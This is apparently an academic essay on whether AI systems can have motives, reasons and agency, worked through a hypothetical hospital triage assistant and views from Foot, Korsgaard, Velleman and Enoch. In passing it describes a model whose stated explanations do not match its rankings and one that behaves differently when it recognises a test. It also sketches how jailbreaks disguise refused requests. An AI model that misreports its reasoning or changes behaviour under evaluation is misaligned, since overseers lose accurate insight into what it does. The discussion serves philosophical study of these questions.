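A prompted pattern is behaviour that depends on text the model has just read and disappears when that text changes, as the love of roses did. To find out whether the triage assistant has a motive, we could start with four patients for whom the rows of the table imply different choices. A calm woman is the most urgent case because her haemoglobin is falling fast. A man is shouting, and the nurses would put him first. Another man is pale and sweating and looks the most ill. A teenager has just run up three flights of stairs, so her pulse and breathing give her the highest score on the chart. The assistant's choice of whom to put first would give us some evidence about its motive, but we would need many such cases to rule out accidents.

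Next, we could change the circumstances. Zare proposes looking for dispositions that remain stable when researchers disturb the system, move it to unfamiliar conditions or change its incentives. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing for justice by placing a system sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority of a democratic process, to see whether it keeps to the same principles when they no longer benefit it. In the hospital, we might set up cases where the correct ranking is the one nurses will complain about.

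Taking away the assistant's usual means is more revealing. Suppose we delete every description of appearance from the notes. If the assistant merely sorted patients by words such as "pale", it would now produce a poor ranking and carry on. If it asks someone to check how the patients look, it is treating the missing information as something it needs, which is hard to explain unless it has an end that the information would serve. If it asks for blood tests instead, perhaps it was trying to rank patients by urgency and used appearance as the best sign available.

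We can't just ask a model what motivates it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite findings that a model's written reasoning doesn't always cause the action it chooses. A capable system may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Examining the model's internal states may help with both problems. If researchers find a state that seems to represent urgency, they can weaken it and see whether the assistant both changes its rankings and stops asking for blood tests. A motive should affect both, whereas a habit of ranking might affect only the rankings.

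A prompted goal can still be a kind of motive. If a friend asks me to buy milk, I want to buy it only because she asked, but I do want to, and I have a reason to look for an open shop. Suppose the assistant follows the hospital's chart carefully, even asking for a missing pulse reading, and then ranks patients alphabetically with equal care when somebody changes the instructions. Its lasting motive, if it has one, is to follow instructions.

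## Standards built into agency itself

Ines wants her patients to recover, Caligula wants people to suffer, and the triage assistant may want only to follow its instructions. On a motivational account, they need not share any reasons. Constitutivists think they must share at least one if all three are agents. In their view, acting requires having a certain aim, so every agent has that aim and is subject to the standard it sets.

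The argument has the form of a functional account. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, imagines someone asking how to build a ladder. It should have sides to hold the rungs, and rungs so that people can climb it. If the person then asks why people should be able to climb it, we can only say that this is what ladders are for. Constitutivists hope to end questions about what to do in the same way, by appealing to what acting is for. But a ladder has no motives, whereas the aim of action guides agents whenever they act. An agent therefore could not dismiss the standard as other people's concern, the way Foot's club member dismissed the smoking-room rule.

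Katsafanas, in *Constitutivism*, states the general idea in two parts:

- An activity *constitutively aims* at a goal if and only if every instance of it aims at that goal, and aiming at the goal is part of what makes something an instance of the activity.
- If an activity aims at a goal, the goal is a standard of success for it and gives the people engaged in it reasons to act.

The aim of chess is checkmate, if we ignore draws. Someone who moves the pieces without trying for checkmate isn't playing chess, though someone who tries and fails is still playing, but unsuccessfully. It is much less obvious that cooking breakfast and paying a parking fine share an aim. Constitutivists therefore start from an account of action that nearly everyone would accept and try to derive a shared aim from it.

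### Unifying the agent

Christine Korsgaard begins with the difference between acting and twitching. When Ines's eyelid twitches, something in her moves, but she doesn't do anything. As Katsafanas reconstructs it, the argument of Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) runs as follows:

1. An action is a movement that belongs to the agent as a whole, not to some part of her.
2. A movement belongs to the whole agent only if she acts on a principle.
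3. Some principles unify an agent more than others.
4. Only Kant's categorical imperative, which tells us to act on principles that we could will as universal laws, unifies an agent fully.
5. So the categorical imperative is the standard for all action.

Suppose that at the end of her shift Ines wants to go to bed but is also worried about her quiet patient. If the stronger feeling just moves her legs, it is hard to say that *she* has done anything. But if she decides that a falling haemoglobin matters more than being tired, then walking to the bedside is her own act. Korsgaard adds that the principle behind her decision must cover more than this one occasion. If Ines adopted a new principle to suit each impulse, her will would be no different from her impulses.

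This makes it plausible that acting involves principles, but a principle can cover other occasions without being one that everyone could follow. Caligula might live by the principle that other people exist for his amusement. He applies it every day and it orders his whole life, so he seems at least as unified as Ines, who is torn at the end of every shift. Katsafanas makes the related complaint that Korsgaard claims to start from a minimal idea of action but relies on a much more controversial one.

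Silverstein raises a different problem, which is how Korsgaard can account for bad actions. Korsgaard says that a house is whatever is organised so that it can shelter people. On that definition, a building that cannot shelter anyone is not a house at all, so it cannot be a bad one. Likewise, if acting consists in unifying oneself, someone who fails to do this has not acted at all, so she cannot have acted badly. Korsgaard replies that unity comes in degrees, and that a bad action unifies its agent only partly. But Silverstein points out that the standard then applies less to someone's behaviour the worse that behaviour is. The philosopher Peter Railton had complained that constitutivists offer "xenophobia, not criticism", because they can only dismiss such a person as not one of us.

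### Making sense of oneself

David Velleman avoids this problem because on his view an agent only has to be *guided* by the aim of action, not achieve it. His argument has four steps:

1. People usually know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves.
2. The best explanation is that they have a standing desire to understand themselves, which inclines them to do what they already expect to do.
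3. This desire helps to regulate everything people do intentionally, so action aims at self-understanding.
4. An aim sets a standard of success, and a standard of success yields a standard of correctness. An action is therefore better the more sense the agent can make of it, and reasons are the considerations that help her make sense of it.

Ines knows, without looking at which way her feet are pointing, that she is going to check on her patient. She expected to go because going fits her picture of herself as a careful nurse, and the expectation helped make her go. If she snaps at a patient she likes and can't think why, she has still acted, since her desire to understand herself played a part, but she has acted badly by Velleman's standard.

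A cruel man may fully understand his own cruelty, so he doesn't obviously fail this standard. Velleman claims only that the norms he derives favour morality "without guaranteeing or requiring it".

### From an aim to a reason

Silverstein thinks that Velleman's fourth step infers correctness from success without enough support. If someone throws a ball of paper at a bin, she succeeds if it goes in. This follows from what she was trying to do, but it doesn't show that she had any reason to do it. An appeal to function has the same problem. A knife made of cotton would be a terrible knife, but even a professional knife-maker has no reason to use steel unless there is a reason to make a knife that cuts. Velleman and Katsafanas could add a principle that people have reason to pursue their aims, but a constitutivist who wants to explain *all* reasons for action can't assume that one at the start.

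Silverstein offers a way to close this gap. Reasoning about what to do normally ends in an action or an intention, so he takes the aim of action to be the aim of practical reasoning as well. He then proposes that reasons for action just are the considerations that figure in practical reasoning that achieves its aim. If Velleman is right about the aim, the falling haemoglobin is a reason for Ines because it figures in reasoning that leads her to do what she can best understand. This closes the gap only for those who accept Silverstein's account of what a reason is. Someone who thinks the patient's danger is a reason because of what might happen to the patient will feel that Silverstein is describing something other than reasons.

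Katsafanas prefers a more modest goal for constitutivism. He argues that we would learn a great deal if we could derive the wrongness of cruelty from only the assumption that people have reason to take the means to their ends. That is true, but it turns constitutivism into a version of the motivational account in which every agent shares one desire. Katsafanas himself describes aim-based theories, such as Velleman's, as roughly Humean.

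### The shmagent

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) raises an objection to every version of constitutivism. He imagines a *shmagent*, a being as much like an agent as possible except that it lacks whatever aim constitutes agency. When a constitutivist tells it that it can't act without aiming at self-understanding, the shmagent says that it is happy not to act and asks why it should be an agent. The rules of chess give someone a reason to move a bishop diagonally only if she has a reason to play chess. If agency is similar, constitutivists need a reason to be an agent that doesn't come from agency itself.

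Many constitutivists reply that nobody can opt out of agency the way one can opt out of chess. Korsgaard points out that someone who stands still to avoid acting has chosen to stand still. Luca Ferrero argues that asking for reasons is an exercise of agency, so nobody can ask Enoch's question from outside agency. Velleman thinks that anyone who asks why she should aim to understand herself is seeking to understand herself, and so already has that aim.

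But being unable to stop doing something doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2018) illustrates Enoch's point with someone who makes up a game of stealing food from children and can't stop playing it. The game has good and bad moves, but the player still has no reason to take the food. Enoch answers Ferrero with the example of a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers. There is something incoherent about her writing it, but her argument could still be sound.

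Paakkunainen's own reply is better. A tomato is red because of how its surface reflects light, and the properties that make it red don't have to be red themselves. Similarly, facts about agency might explain why certain considerations are reasons without there being a further reason to be an agent. If every explanation of reasons had to begin with another reason, nobody could explain why there are any reasons.

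This deals with the shmagent's question, but constitutivists still have to say what makes agency different from the food-stealing game. Paakkunainen suggests that, because reasons are the considerations that good deliberation takes into account, constitutivists should argue that deliberating well is the same as deliberating well *as an agent*. By contrast, someone may deliberate excellently as a jewel thief but badly overall. To show that agency is special, Paakkunainen would work out its standards independently and see whether they match our firmest judgements about what people have reason to do. Velleman's standard does poorly on this test if a Caligula who understands himself can meet it.

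### Being human and being an agent

Katsafanas thinks that constitutivism succeeds where Aristotelian theories fail. A person can still ask why she should care about being a good human being, as Moosavi noted of Foot's theory. Aloysius Ventham (2025), in *Agency as Normative Kind*, replies that constitutivism is itself a form of Aristotelianism. Katsafanas's doubter asks why she should be a good member of her kind, and Enoch's shmagent asks why it should belong to the kind at all. Aloysius Ventham thinks that both questions have the same answer, which is that we cannot help having the aim in question. He sets out the Aristotelian version like this:

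1. All action aims at flourishing.
2. To flourish is to act virtuously.
3. To act virtuously is to act in accordance with a rational principle.
4. So all action aims at accordance with a rational principle, and an action is good to the degree that it achieves this.

To support the first step, he imagines being asked why he is making porridge. He wants fuel for a run, he runs to stay fit, and he wants to stay fit so that he can enjoy physical activities when he is older. He wants that because it makes him happy, and it would be strange to ask why he wants to be happy. On this view, a person who asks why she should mind being a defective human being is already trying not to be one.

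The argument shows at most that the two theories are in the same position. If an appeal to inescapable aims answers Enoch, it also answers Katsafanas, but the food-stealing game suggests that it answers neither. The fourth step also has a gap, because someone can aim at a thing without aiming at what it consists in. The man with the petrol bottle wanted to drink what was in the bottle but did not want to drink petrol. A man who pursues happiness by cheating his partners may be failing to get what he wants, but he isn't aiming at justice.

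This version of Aristotle is also far from Foot's, because it has a motivational element that hers lacks. For Foot, shallow roots are a defect in an oak even though the oak aims at nothing. Aloysius Ventham, by contrast, answers the person who asks why she should care by appealing to what people can't help aiming at. The standard applies to machines only if it comes from being an agent rather than from being human, in which case it applies to any machine that is an agent.

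### A machine shmagent

Enoch invented the shmagent to test an argument, but a trained system might actually be one. Suppose the triage assistant plans its day, reserves scanner slots and explains its rankings when a doctor asks. The doctor then shows it that its explanations don't fit its rankings. It apologises and writes a new explanation, but it goes on ranking patients exactly as before, and the new explanation doesn't fit those rankings either. A person who wanted to understand herself would try to make the two match. The assistant seems to do much of what agents do without having Velleman's aim of self-understanding.

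The doctor's test is better evidence of whether a language model has that aim than the model's resemblance to Velleman's agents, because it checks whether the model tries to make its conduct and self-description agree. Velleman's agents tend to do what they expect to do, and a language model produces the text that it predicts, but it first learned to predict other people's writing. Ines, by contrast, expects to check on her patient because of what she knows about herself, and she would be troubled to find herself walking past his bed.

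The assistant could also write out Enoch's question and produce a competent discussion of it. Ferrero would have to say either that the assistant isn't really asking for reasons or that it is an agent. Paakkunainen, however, thinks a being that never acts might still be able to reason about theoretical matters and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. Language models make such a being easier to imagine, even if current ones don't reason in the relevant sense.

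A machine like this would not refute constitutivism. According to Paakkunainen, Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that it makes no sense to say a being that cannot choose has a reason to choose agency. If so, the machine has no reason to be an agent and is not at fault for not being one. But the example does show that agency is inescapable only for those who are already agents. Developers can decide whether to build an agent, and they may have good reasons to, for instance if they want a system whose explanations match what it does. Those reasons belong to the developers, not the machine.

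Korsgaard's account gives a different test. Kohler (2021) explains that Korsgaard departs from Kant by counting animals as agents. An animal acts when its movements respond to its representation of the world, and it can fall under the standards of action without knowingly trying to meet them. The triage assistant's rankings respond to what the notes say about patients, so it may meet this part of the test. The test also requires an agent to be unified, and it is harder to say what that would mean for the assistant. The same model could be ranking patients in forty hospitals at once, following a different chart in each, with no record in one hospital of what it did in another. If the model is the agent, it is acting on forty principles at once, whereas a running copy counted as an agent would have a single principle, which would last only until somebody edited its instructions.

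### Boundaries that are not for sale

In the preprint *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that language models trained with human ratings cannot be agents. In her view, an agent must be able to treat some boundaries as non-tradeable, meaning that no benefit could justify crossing them. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, prompted by an alarm that doesn't depend on weighing benefits against harms. Her example is an aircraft in a storm whose instruments contradict each other. The autopilot keeps calculating the best course from meaningless readings, but a human pilot stops relying on them because carrying on would be impermissible.

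Her argument about boundaries can be put in four steps:

1. Training needs a single score, so it has to convert accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into amounts of the same thing.
2. A system trained in this way chooses its outputs by maximising that score.
3. Whatever maximises a single score will give up any one value for enough of another. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction.
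4. So such a system has no non-tradeable boundaries.

The first step is roughly right about the usual training procedure. The second confuses how a system was trained with how it operates. When the hospital's assistant ranks a patient, the program that estimated the nurses' approval is normally no longer running. The software may always pick the fragment of text that the model rates most probable, but that isn't the same as calculating which answer would earn the most reward. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coins it had been rewarded for collecting.

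Sarma makes much the same point about humans. A critic might object that natural selection also maximised a single quantity, reproductive success, so humans should be unable to hold boundaries either. She answers that selection shaped the mechanisms in our brains but doesn't govern how they work now, and that some of them can override our pursuit of reward. This is a good answer, but it could be given equally well for a trained model. Sarma says the cases differ because maximising an objective determines everything a trained system does. But this only repeats the second step, and the human case shows why that step needs an argument.

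Training with a single score can produce a fixed boundary. Suppose the triage assistant gains 1 point when the nurses approve of a ranking, loses 5 whenever it ranks a patient whose blood test is missing, and scores 0 if it stops and calls a nurse. Ranking a patient without a test can never score more than −4, so training favours stopping whenever the test is missing, and may leave the assistant with a simple habit of doing so. Telling the installed assistant that a hundred nurses would welcome an immediate ranking would not change this habit, because it depends only on whether the test is there.

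Sarma's third step is more plausible when a system maximises a score while it operates. Even then, if satisfaction can never be worth more than 10 points, the system will never accept a certain loss of 100 points of accuracy for it. It might still accept a 5% *risk* of that loss, since this lowers its expected accuracy score by only 5 points. Designers could prevent this too, by having the system compare options by expected accuracy first and consider satisfaction only to break ties. Sarma objects that the point at which such a system turns to satisfaction reveals a threshold at which accuracy becomes tradeable, but this is true only if the designers let small differences in expected accuracy count as ties.

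She could also object that stopping is a mere rule, whereas agents respond to norms, which apply in situations that no list of rules anticipates. An assistant that stops only for missing blood tests has indeed learned very little about caution. But this objection is about how well a system recognises new cases, and we can't infer that from the fact that its training used a single score.

Agency probably does not require non-tradeable boundaries. A doctor who would falsify a ranking for a large enough bribe treats his honesty as tradeable, but he certainly acts when he takes the money, and we blame him for it. Sarma would say that the doctor has the capacity to hold a boundary and fails to use it, whereas a trained system never had the capacity. If so, we need a way to tell whether a system has that capacity.

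Sarma cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. She thinks they work by making compliance score higher than refusal. Some may instead disguise the request so that the model doesn't classify it as one it should refuse. To tell which happens in the assistant, we could first give it increasingly strong reasons to rank a patient whose blood test is plainly missing. Then we could hide the gap by typing "normal, see attached" in the results box and attaching nothing. If it refuses every time the gap is visible but ranks the patient when the gap is hidden, it isn't giving up the boundary for a higher score, though the hospital would still need to train it to open attachments.

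## Whether a standard binds a system that is unmoved by it

Suppose a triage assistant has learned to put the most ill-looking patients first and has no motivation to get urgent cases treated early. It ranks a quiet woman with falling haemoglobin last, below a man who is pale and sweating, and the nurses are happy with the list. The ranking is wrong, and on some functional accounts the assistant is also defective. On a motivational account, it may still have no reason to rank her higher, because doing so would serve none of its aims.

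Foot held each side of this disagreement at different times. She was thinking about people, but her reasons for changing her mind help show what it would take for a standard to bind someone indifferent to it.

### Foot's change of mind

In the late 1950s Foot argued that everyone has a reason to be just because being just benefits them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she compared injustice to a bodily injury. Whatever their plans, people need the help and trust of others, just as they need working limbs. But a person sometimes dies because she acted justly, and Foot later cited such "tight corners" as a reason for giving up the argument.

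By 1972 Foot thought that morality gives reasons only to those who care about something it protects, such as other people's welfare or liberty. A man who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", since he need not be defeating any purpose of his own. We may insist that he *has to* keep his promises, but Foot could find no sense of "has to" that would support this. A nurse has to make her rounds because she has accepted a job, but she can resign. The feeling that morality binds us more tightly than this might be like the sensation of falling that people can have when they are not moving. This conclusion did not alarm Foot. The defence of besieged Leningrad against the German army depended only on the loyalty its citizens happened to share, and she thought that moral people could likewise see themselves as volunteers.

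Even in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot made an exception for self-interest. She held that a person's own interests give that person reasons whether or not he cares about them. But if a man's health in twenty years gives him a reason now, although he is indifferent to it, Foot needs to explain why a stranger's health could not do the same.

Foot later used this problem against other people. *The Grammar of Goodness* (Voorhoeve, 2009) records a conversation in which she asked Voorhoeve about a young smoker who doesn't care that he may have lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve was inclined to say that the smoker was missing something he should recognise. Foot replied that anyone who counts prudence as part of rationality will struggle to find a reason to leave out justice and charity. A Humean might answer that the smoker will care about his lungs when he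 is older, and will still be the same person. But Foot could ask why an end he doesn't have yet should count when an end someone else already has does not.

She credited her new view to Warren Quinn, who invented the man who turns on radios. Foot (2004), in *Rationality and Goodness*, reports an argument of his that goes roughly like this:

1. We treat practical rationality as a master virtue, whose verdict settles what to do.
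2. A kind of rationality that permitted or even required disgraceful acts would not deserve this status.
3. So a theory on which disgraceful acts can be fully rational has not described practical rationality correctly.

Quinn thus reversed the usual order by holding rationality to a moral standard. Foot's example is a farm boy from the Sudetenland, whom the Nazis condemned to death in 1944 for refusing to join the SS. Foot thought neither his desires nor his long-term interests could explain why his choice was rational, and she saw this as a fault in theories that base rationality only on desires and interests.

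A follower of Williams can explain why the farm boy had a reason to refuse. He wrote to his parents that he would rather die than have such deeds on his conscience, so he could have reached his refusal by deliberating from what he cared about most. A neighbour who joins without a qualm is a harder case. Williams would have to allow that the neighbour may have had no reason to refuse, and on Quinn's argument this counts against the theory. A Humean can deny the argument's first step by holding that rationality is only skill in pursuing one's ends, and that we should never have expected it to be a master virtue. This position is consistent, and close to Foot's own in 1972, but it lets the neighbour admit that he is wicked while denying that he is mistaken about what he has reason to do.

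In *Natural Goodness*, Foot could say that a cool, calculating man who cares nothing for morality is mistaken, because she takes reasoning well as a human being to include recognising other people's claims as well as finding means to ends. She told Voorhoeve that "irrational" might not be quite the word for him, but he is still defective because he is "failing to recognize and act on something that is a reason".

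### Whether the later answer carries over to an artefact

The calculating man's failure is a defect because human beings need to respond to such reasons to live as they do. The assistant's failure to recognise a patient's danger as a reason to rank her higher is not a defect in this sense, because the assistant has no life in which it needs anything. The hospital and the patients need it to respond to urgency, but this gives *them* a reason to correct it, just as a family that needs hot water has a reason to mend the boiler. Foot confined natural goodness and defect to living things.

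A defect in reasoning also presupposes an ability to reason. An owl that can't see in the dark has defective eyes, but an oak isn't blind, because oaks don't see. Otto, the nurse who doesn't care whether patients recover, belongs to a kind whose members weigh reasons, so Foot can call his will defective even if he never gives their recovery any weight. To call the assistant's will defective, we would have to know that systems of its kind characteristically reason about what to do, and that they do so because of what they are, regardless of what their buyers want from them.

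Some critics doubt that Foot's answer works even for people. Levy argues that natural goodness is not an adequate foundation for practical rationality. According to *How to Be an Ethical Naturalist*, philosophers who stress the objective norms of a species fail to show how those norms could guide someone who is deliberating. *"Why Should I?" Can Foot Convince the Sceptic?* (2018) raises the question of whether the "ought" that applies to a plant is the one a person uses when she concludes that she ought to do something. The gap is easy to see in a machine. The doctor can add a full and accurate description of the assistant's defect to its instructions, but if nothing in the assistant responds to being defective, it will rank the woman last again.

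Quinn's reversal carries over to machines more easily, because it does not depend on life forms. If a machine reasons about what to do, his argument counts against any theory on which it reasons perfectly when it leaves a woman to bleed for the sake of the nurses' approval. But the argument is only about what good reasoning is like, so it gives us no grounds for thinking that a particular machine reasons.

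### The amoralist

Foot's villain agrees that what he does is immoral and does it anyway. Philosophers call him an *amoralist* if he makes moral judgements sincerely and they do not move him at all. They disagree about whether such a person is possible. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu 2026) defines *motivational internalism* as the view that a sincere moral judgement is necessarily linked to at least a minimal motivation to act on it, and *motivational externalism* as the denial of any necessary link. The Owen Wingrave case raised a different question, which was whether a person can have a reason that nothing in him could lead him to act on.

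A good deal depends on the answer. *Moral Motivation* sets out a popular argument that moral claims do not describe objective facts:

1. All reasons for action come from desires.
2. Beliefs about objective facts do not entail any desires.
3. Moral attitudes entail reasons for action, since anyone who sincerely says that an act is wrong must have some motivation to avoid it.
4. So moral attitudes are not beliefs about objective facts.

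If an amoralist is possible, the third step fails. It also equates having a reason with having a motivation, which the later Foot would reject. She could agree that the calculating man feels no motivation and still insist that he has a reason.

Internalists usually say that the supposed amoralist uses moral words in inverted commas. On their view, when he calls theft wrong, he means that other people call it wrong, much as an atheist may explain which foods a religion forbids. This fits some cynics, but not everyone who is unmoved. Suppose that after months of night shifts, Ines still thinks she ought to check on her patient, but feels nothing and stays in her chair. This is still her own opinion, and she means the same thing by it as she did last month, when the same thought moved her to get up.

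Internalists can accommodate her by weakening their view to say that moral judgements motivate people who are not exhausted or depressed. That view is plausible, but it makes the link between judgement and motivation a fact about well-functioning human minds, and we can't assume that a machine's judgements, if it makes any, would work the same way.

### A model that states a norm and breaks it

Suppose the doctor asks the assistant how patients should be ranked. It replies that urgency comes first and that appearances can mislead, then again ranks the pale man above the bleeding woman. A strict internalist will conclude that the assistant did not sincerely judge that urgency comes first. An externalist will say that it may have. The sentence may also have expressed no judgement at all, if the assistant produced it only because it learned to write from people who believe such things.

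A human amoralist's behaviour, as well as his words, can show that he understands moral norms. He hides what he stole, complains when someone robs him, and can tell which of two frauds is worse. We could look for similar signs in the assistant. It might find the same fault in another system's list, predict which rankings the doctor will object to, or leave the blood result out of its summary whenever it ranks by appearance. These would be good evidence that it grasps the norm, but they would not show that it accepts it, since someone who used "wrong" only in inverted commas could do the same things. On either view of judgement, then, a correct statement of the norm gives the hospital little assurance that the assistant will follow it.

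An agent can breach a standard without being indifferent to it. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, distinguishes conforming to a norm from being committed to it. Someone can admit that she does too little for people in need and still be committed to helping them. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he says that a committed person is prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and to try to do better. He also cites Raphaël Millière's complaint that current training produces only "shallow alignment", in which models learn to refuse certain requests and repeat safety phrases but not to reason about conflicts between norms, which attackers exploit.

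Fleig-Goldstein doubts that we will soon be able to find commitments by looking for beliefs inside a model. He cites Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), who found that simply adding "not" to a sentence broke methods for detecting a model's beliefs. He instead proposes a behavioural test, on which a system is committed to a goal if and only if it can change how it thinks to keep doing as well as possible when its resources change. Suppose engineers cut the amount of text the assistant can read about each patient from ten pages to two. The assistant passes the test with respect to urgency if it turns straight to the blood results, and fails if it keeps reading the first two pages, which describe how patients look.

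This is a good test of what a system aims at, but it seems too weak as a test of commitment. A chess program that searches fewer moves when it is short of time also makes the best of its resources, and we would hardly say it is prepared to accept criticism for losing.

His view also has an awkward consequence for the amoralist. In a table he offers as a first gloss, a system that breaks a norm is accountable if it is committed to that norm and merely incompetent if it isn't. That sounds right for most machines, but not for Otto, who has no commitment to his patients. If he lets one bleed to death because he can't be bothered to stand up, we blame him precisely for not caring.

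### An ethics of the system's own

Lu asks when an AI system would have an ethics of its own, as opposed to one that its designers imposed. He proposes three conditions:

- *Moral reasoning*: the system can work out which moral principles it should follow, and not merely apply the principles it has been given.
- *Moral intentionality*: it intends to do what is right, on the basis of principles it has worked out.
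- *Moral reflection*: it examines its own principles and revises them when it finds inconsistencies.

A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of a programmed rule does not have moral intentions, and a military drone that learns to spare medics because this earns reward is not engaged in moral reflection. None of the conditions requires consciousness or feeling. Lu compares the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people attributed its success to calculation and rules that humans had supplied. AlphaGo found moves in the board game Go that professionals later studied, and it became natural to say that it understood the game. He thinks we may likewise credit a system with its own ethics when these three capacities explain its moral conduct better than imposed rules or training do.

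Lu denies that any current language model meets the conditions, because a model that predicts the next fragment of text does not derive the principles it should follow. He infers what a model cannot do from how it produces words, which fits badly with his own view that we should look at a system's capacities and not its processes. AlphaGo's designers gave it the aim of choosing the move most likely to win, and Lu does not count this as evidence against its understanding of Go.

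He also claims that his conditions are neutral about whether moral judgement must motivate, even though one of them requires moral intentions. He reasons that intending differs from being motivated. Someone may intend to keep a promise out of duty with little desire to, and someone else may feel compassion for homeless people without planning to help. A machine could therefore intend to do right without any feelings that push it to.

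These examples show that an intention need not come with a strong feeling. But motivational internalism requires only a minimal motivation, and it is hard to see how anyone could intend to phone her sister tonight without being at all moved to do so. A system that meets Lu's condition is therefore moved to do what it judges right. Lu can still claim neutrality, though for a different reason. Internalists say that moral judgement always brings motivation with it, whereas Lu says only that having an ethics of one's own requires both judgement and intention. An externalist can agree and treat the intention as separate from the judgement.

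The conditions are less neutral about the amoralist. An assistant might work out for itself that urgency should come first, revise the details when a doctor points out an inconsistency, and have no intention of acting on any of it. Lu would have to say that this assistant has no ethics of its own, but an externalist could reasonably say that it has an ethics and ignores it.

### Responding to reasons

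Otto is to blame because he could have acted differently for a reason. If his job had depended on it, he would have read the blood result and gone to the bedside. On a view that Fleig-Goldstein traces to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, an agent is responsible for an action if the process that produced it is responsive to reasons. Philosophy Experiments' *The Natural* quotes a related remark by Foot, that practical rationality is "taking the right things as reasons". For example, a child's hunger is a reason to feed the child.

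Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to respond to reasons when adopting ends as well as when choosing means. They criticise the usual practice of giving a machine an objective and having it find the most efficient way to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had proposed that machines instead try to learn what people want while remaining uncertain about it, so that they have an incentive to ask. Wright and Sparks think this is an improvement, but people sometimes want things that are not worth having. In the triage case, the nurses wanted the pale man seen first, so a machine that had learned exactly what they wanted would still have put the bleeding woman last.

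Responding to reasons takes more than reacting to the facts that are reasons. The fact that a room is already warm is a reason to turn the heating off, and a thermostat reacts to the warmth, but it reacts the same way when someone puts a lamp beside it. Suppose we give the assistant pairs of records that differ only in the patient's haemoglobin. If it ranks the patient with the falling result higher, it is at least reacting to the right fact. We can then add that the patient has just received several litres of fluid through a drip, which dilutes the blood and makes the result less worrying. A system that treats the result as evidence of danger should now give it less weight, while a system that has only learned to move patients with falling haemoglobin up the list will not.

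In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) accepts that a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious, but argues that existing AI systems lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. She also distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who are responsible for what they do. A toddler who bites his brother, for example, might act wrongly without being responsible for it. If her argument applies to the triage assistant, the assistant did nothing wrong in putting the woman last, although its ranking was mistaken.

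Responsiveness helps to explain which things can have reasons; a gale, for example, has no reason to spare a roof. But it does not explain what makes the woman's danger a reason, so it does not settle the dispute between Humeans and the later Foot. They will also disagree about how much responsiveness is needed. If a general ability to weigh considerations is enough, Caligula has a reason to spare his victims, and an assistant that can plan its use of the scanner might have a reason to help the woman. If an agent must be able to respond to this particular kind of reason, perhaps neither does. The first answer is easier to accept for Caligula than for the assistant. He knows what pain is like and why he avoids it himself, so he has most of what he needs to see why other people's pain matters. An assistant that has only learned to plan around a busy scanner may have no comparable understanding.

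### The triage assistant by each account

The table uses the error counts from the hospital's review and is based on the assumption that the assistant learned to put patients who look ill first and is unmoved by urgency.

| Account | What its error is | Whose standard it breaks | Does it have a reason to change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural goodness | None, as it has no life form | Nobody's | No |
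| Design function | The 100 rankings that were not by urgency | Its makers' | Not on this ground alone |
| Etiological function | The 40 rankings that nurses rejected | The one that training selected for | Not on this ground alone |
| Role | The same 100 rankings | That of the practice of triage | Not on this ground alone, though the staff have a reason to change it |
| Motivation | The 10 rankings that did not put the ill-looking first | Its own, if it wants anything | Yes, but only for those 10 |
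| Constitutive, on Velleman's version | Ranking by looks while explaining its rankings by urgency | Its own, if it is an agent | Yes, if it is an agent, so that the two match |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Giving no weight to patients' danger | That of good reasoning | Only if it can respond to such reasons |

The doctor is most worried about the 80 wrong rankings that the nurses approved. Three accounts offer the assistant itself a reason to change something, and two of them do little for these patients. On the motivational account, it has a reason to become more consistent about appearance, which might make matters worse. On Velleman's, it could meet the standard by changing its explanation. If it announced that it puts the ill-looking first and went on doing so, its conduct would make perfect sense and the woman would still be last. (If it lacks the aim of understanding itself, as a shmagent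 does, it does not even have a reason to do that.)

The standards in the design and role rows capture the errors that matter here because the makers intended the system to help patients, which is also the purpose of triage. If a system's function worked against its users, as in the cases Nyrup describes, harming them would count as success by the standard in the design row.

Retraining could change the last column. If the hospital trained the assistant until urgency moved it, the 80 rankings would become mistakes by its own standard. But on a motivational account, the assistant has no reason to want the retraining before it happens, whereas Ines might take a course because she already wants to catch more bleeds.

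### The same model in the billing office

Suppose the hospital moves the model, with its weights unchanged, to the billing office, where it checks that each bill matches the patient's record. One morning a record shows that a man's haemoglobin has dropped sharply since midnight and that nobody has looked at the result. The model confirms that the bill is correct and goes on to the next one.

The system has made no error by the standard of its new role. Its makers meant it for triage, so by its original design function it is being used for the wrong job. Its etiological function is still to win the nurses' approval, but no nurse sees the bills, so it is outside its normal conditions, like the heart on the surgeon's tray.

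The standards for living things are harder to change. Foot told Voorhoeve that urban foxes need speed less than foxes once did, so the standard for a good fox may shift as their way of life changes. A predator that lacked fierceness might suit a zoo, but the lack could still be a defect, because a few captive animals do not change how the species lives. The model has no species whose way of life keeps its standard stable, and a manager can change that standard overnight with a memo.

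Whether the model has a reason to alert the ward depends on what moves it, or on what it can respond to. If its only lasting motive is to follow instructions, then on a motivational account it has no such reason, because its instructions are about bills. If it had come to care about urgency, it would have a reason, and its new job would not cancel that reason. If Ines were working in the billing office while her back recovered, she would certainly phone the ward, and she would be right to do so even if a colleague reminded her that patients were no longer her responsibility.

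### A copy with no history

Suppose a faulty disk fills with random numbers that, by an almost impossible coincidence, exactly match those that make up the triage assistant. Nobody designed or trained this copy. A technician discovers that it ranks patients and installs it in another hospital, where it also ranks a quiet woman with falling haemoglobin last.

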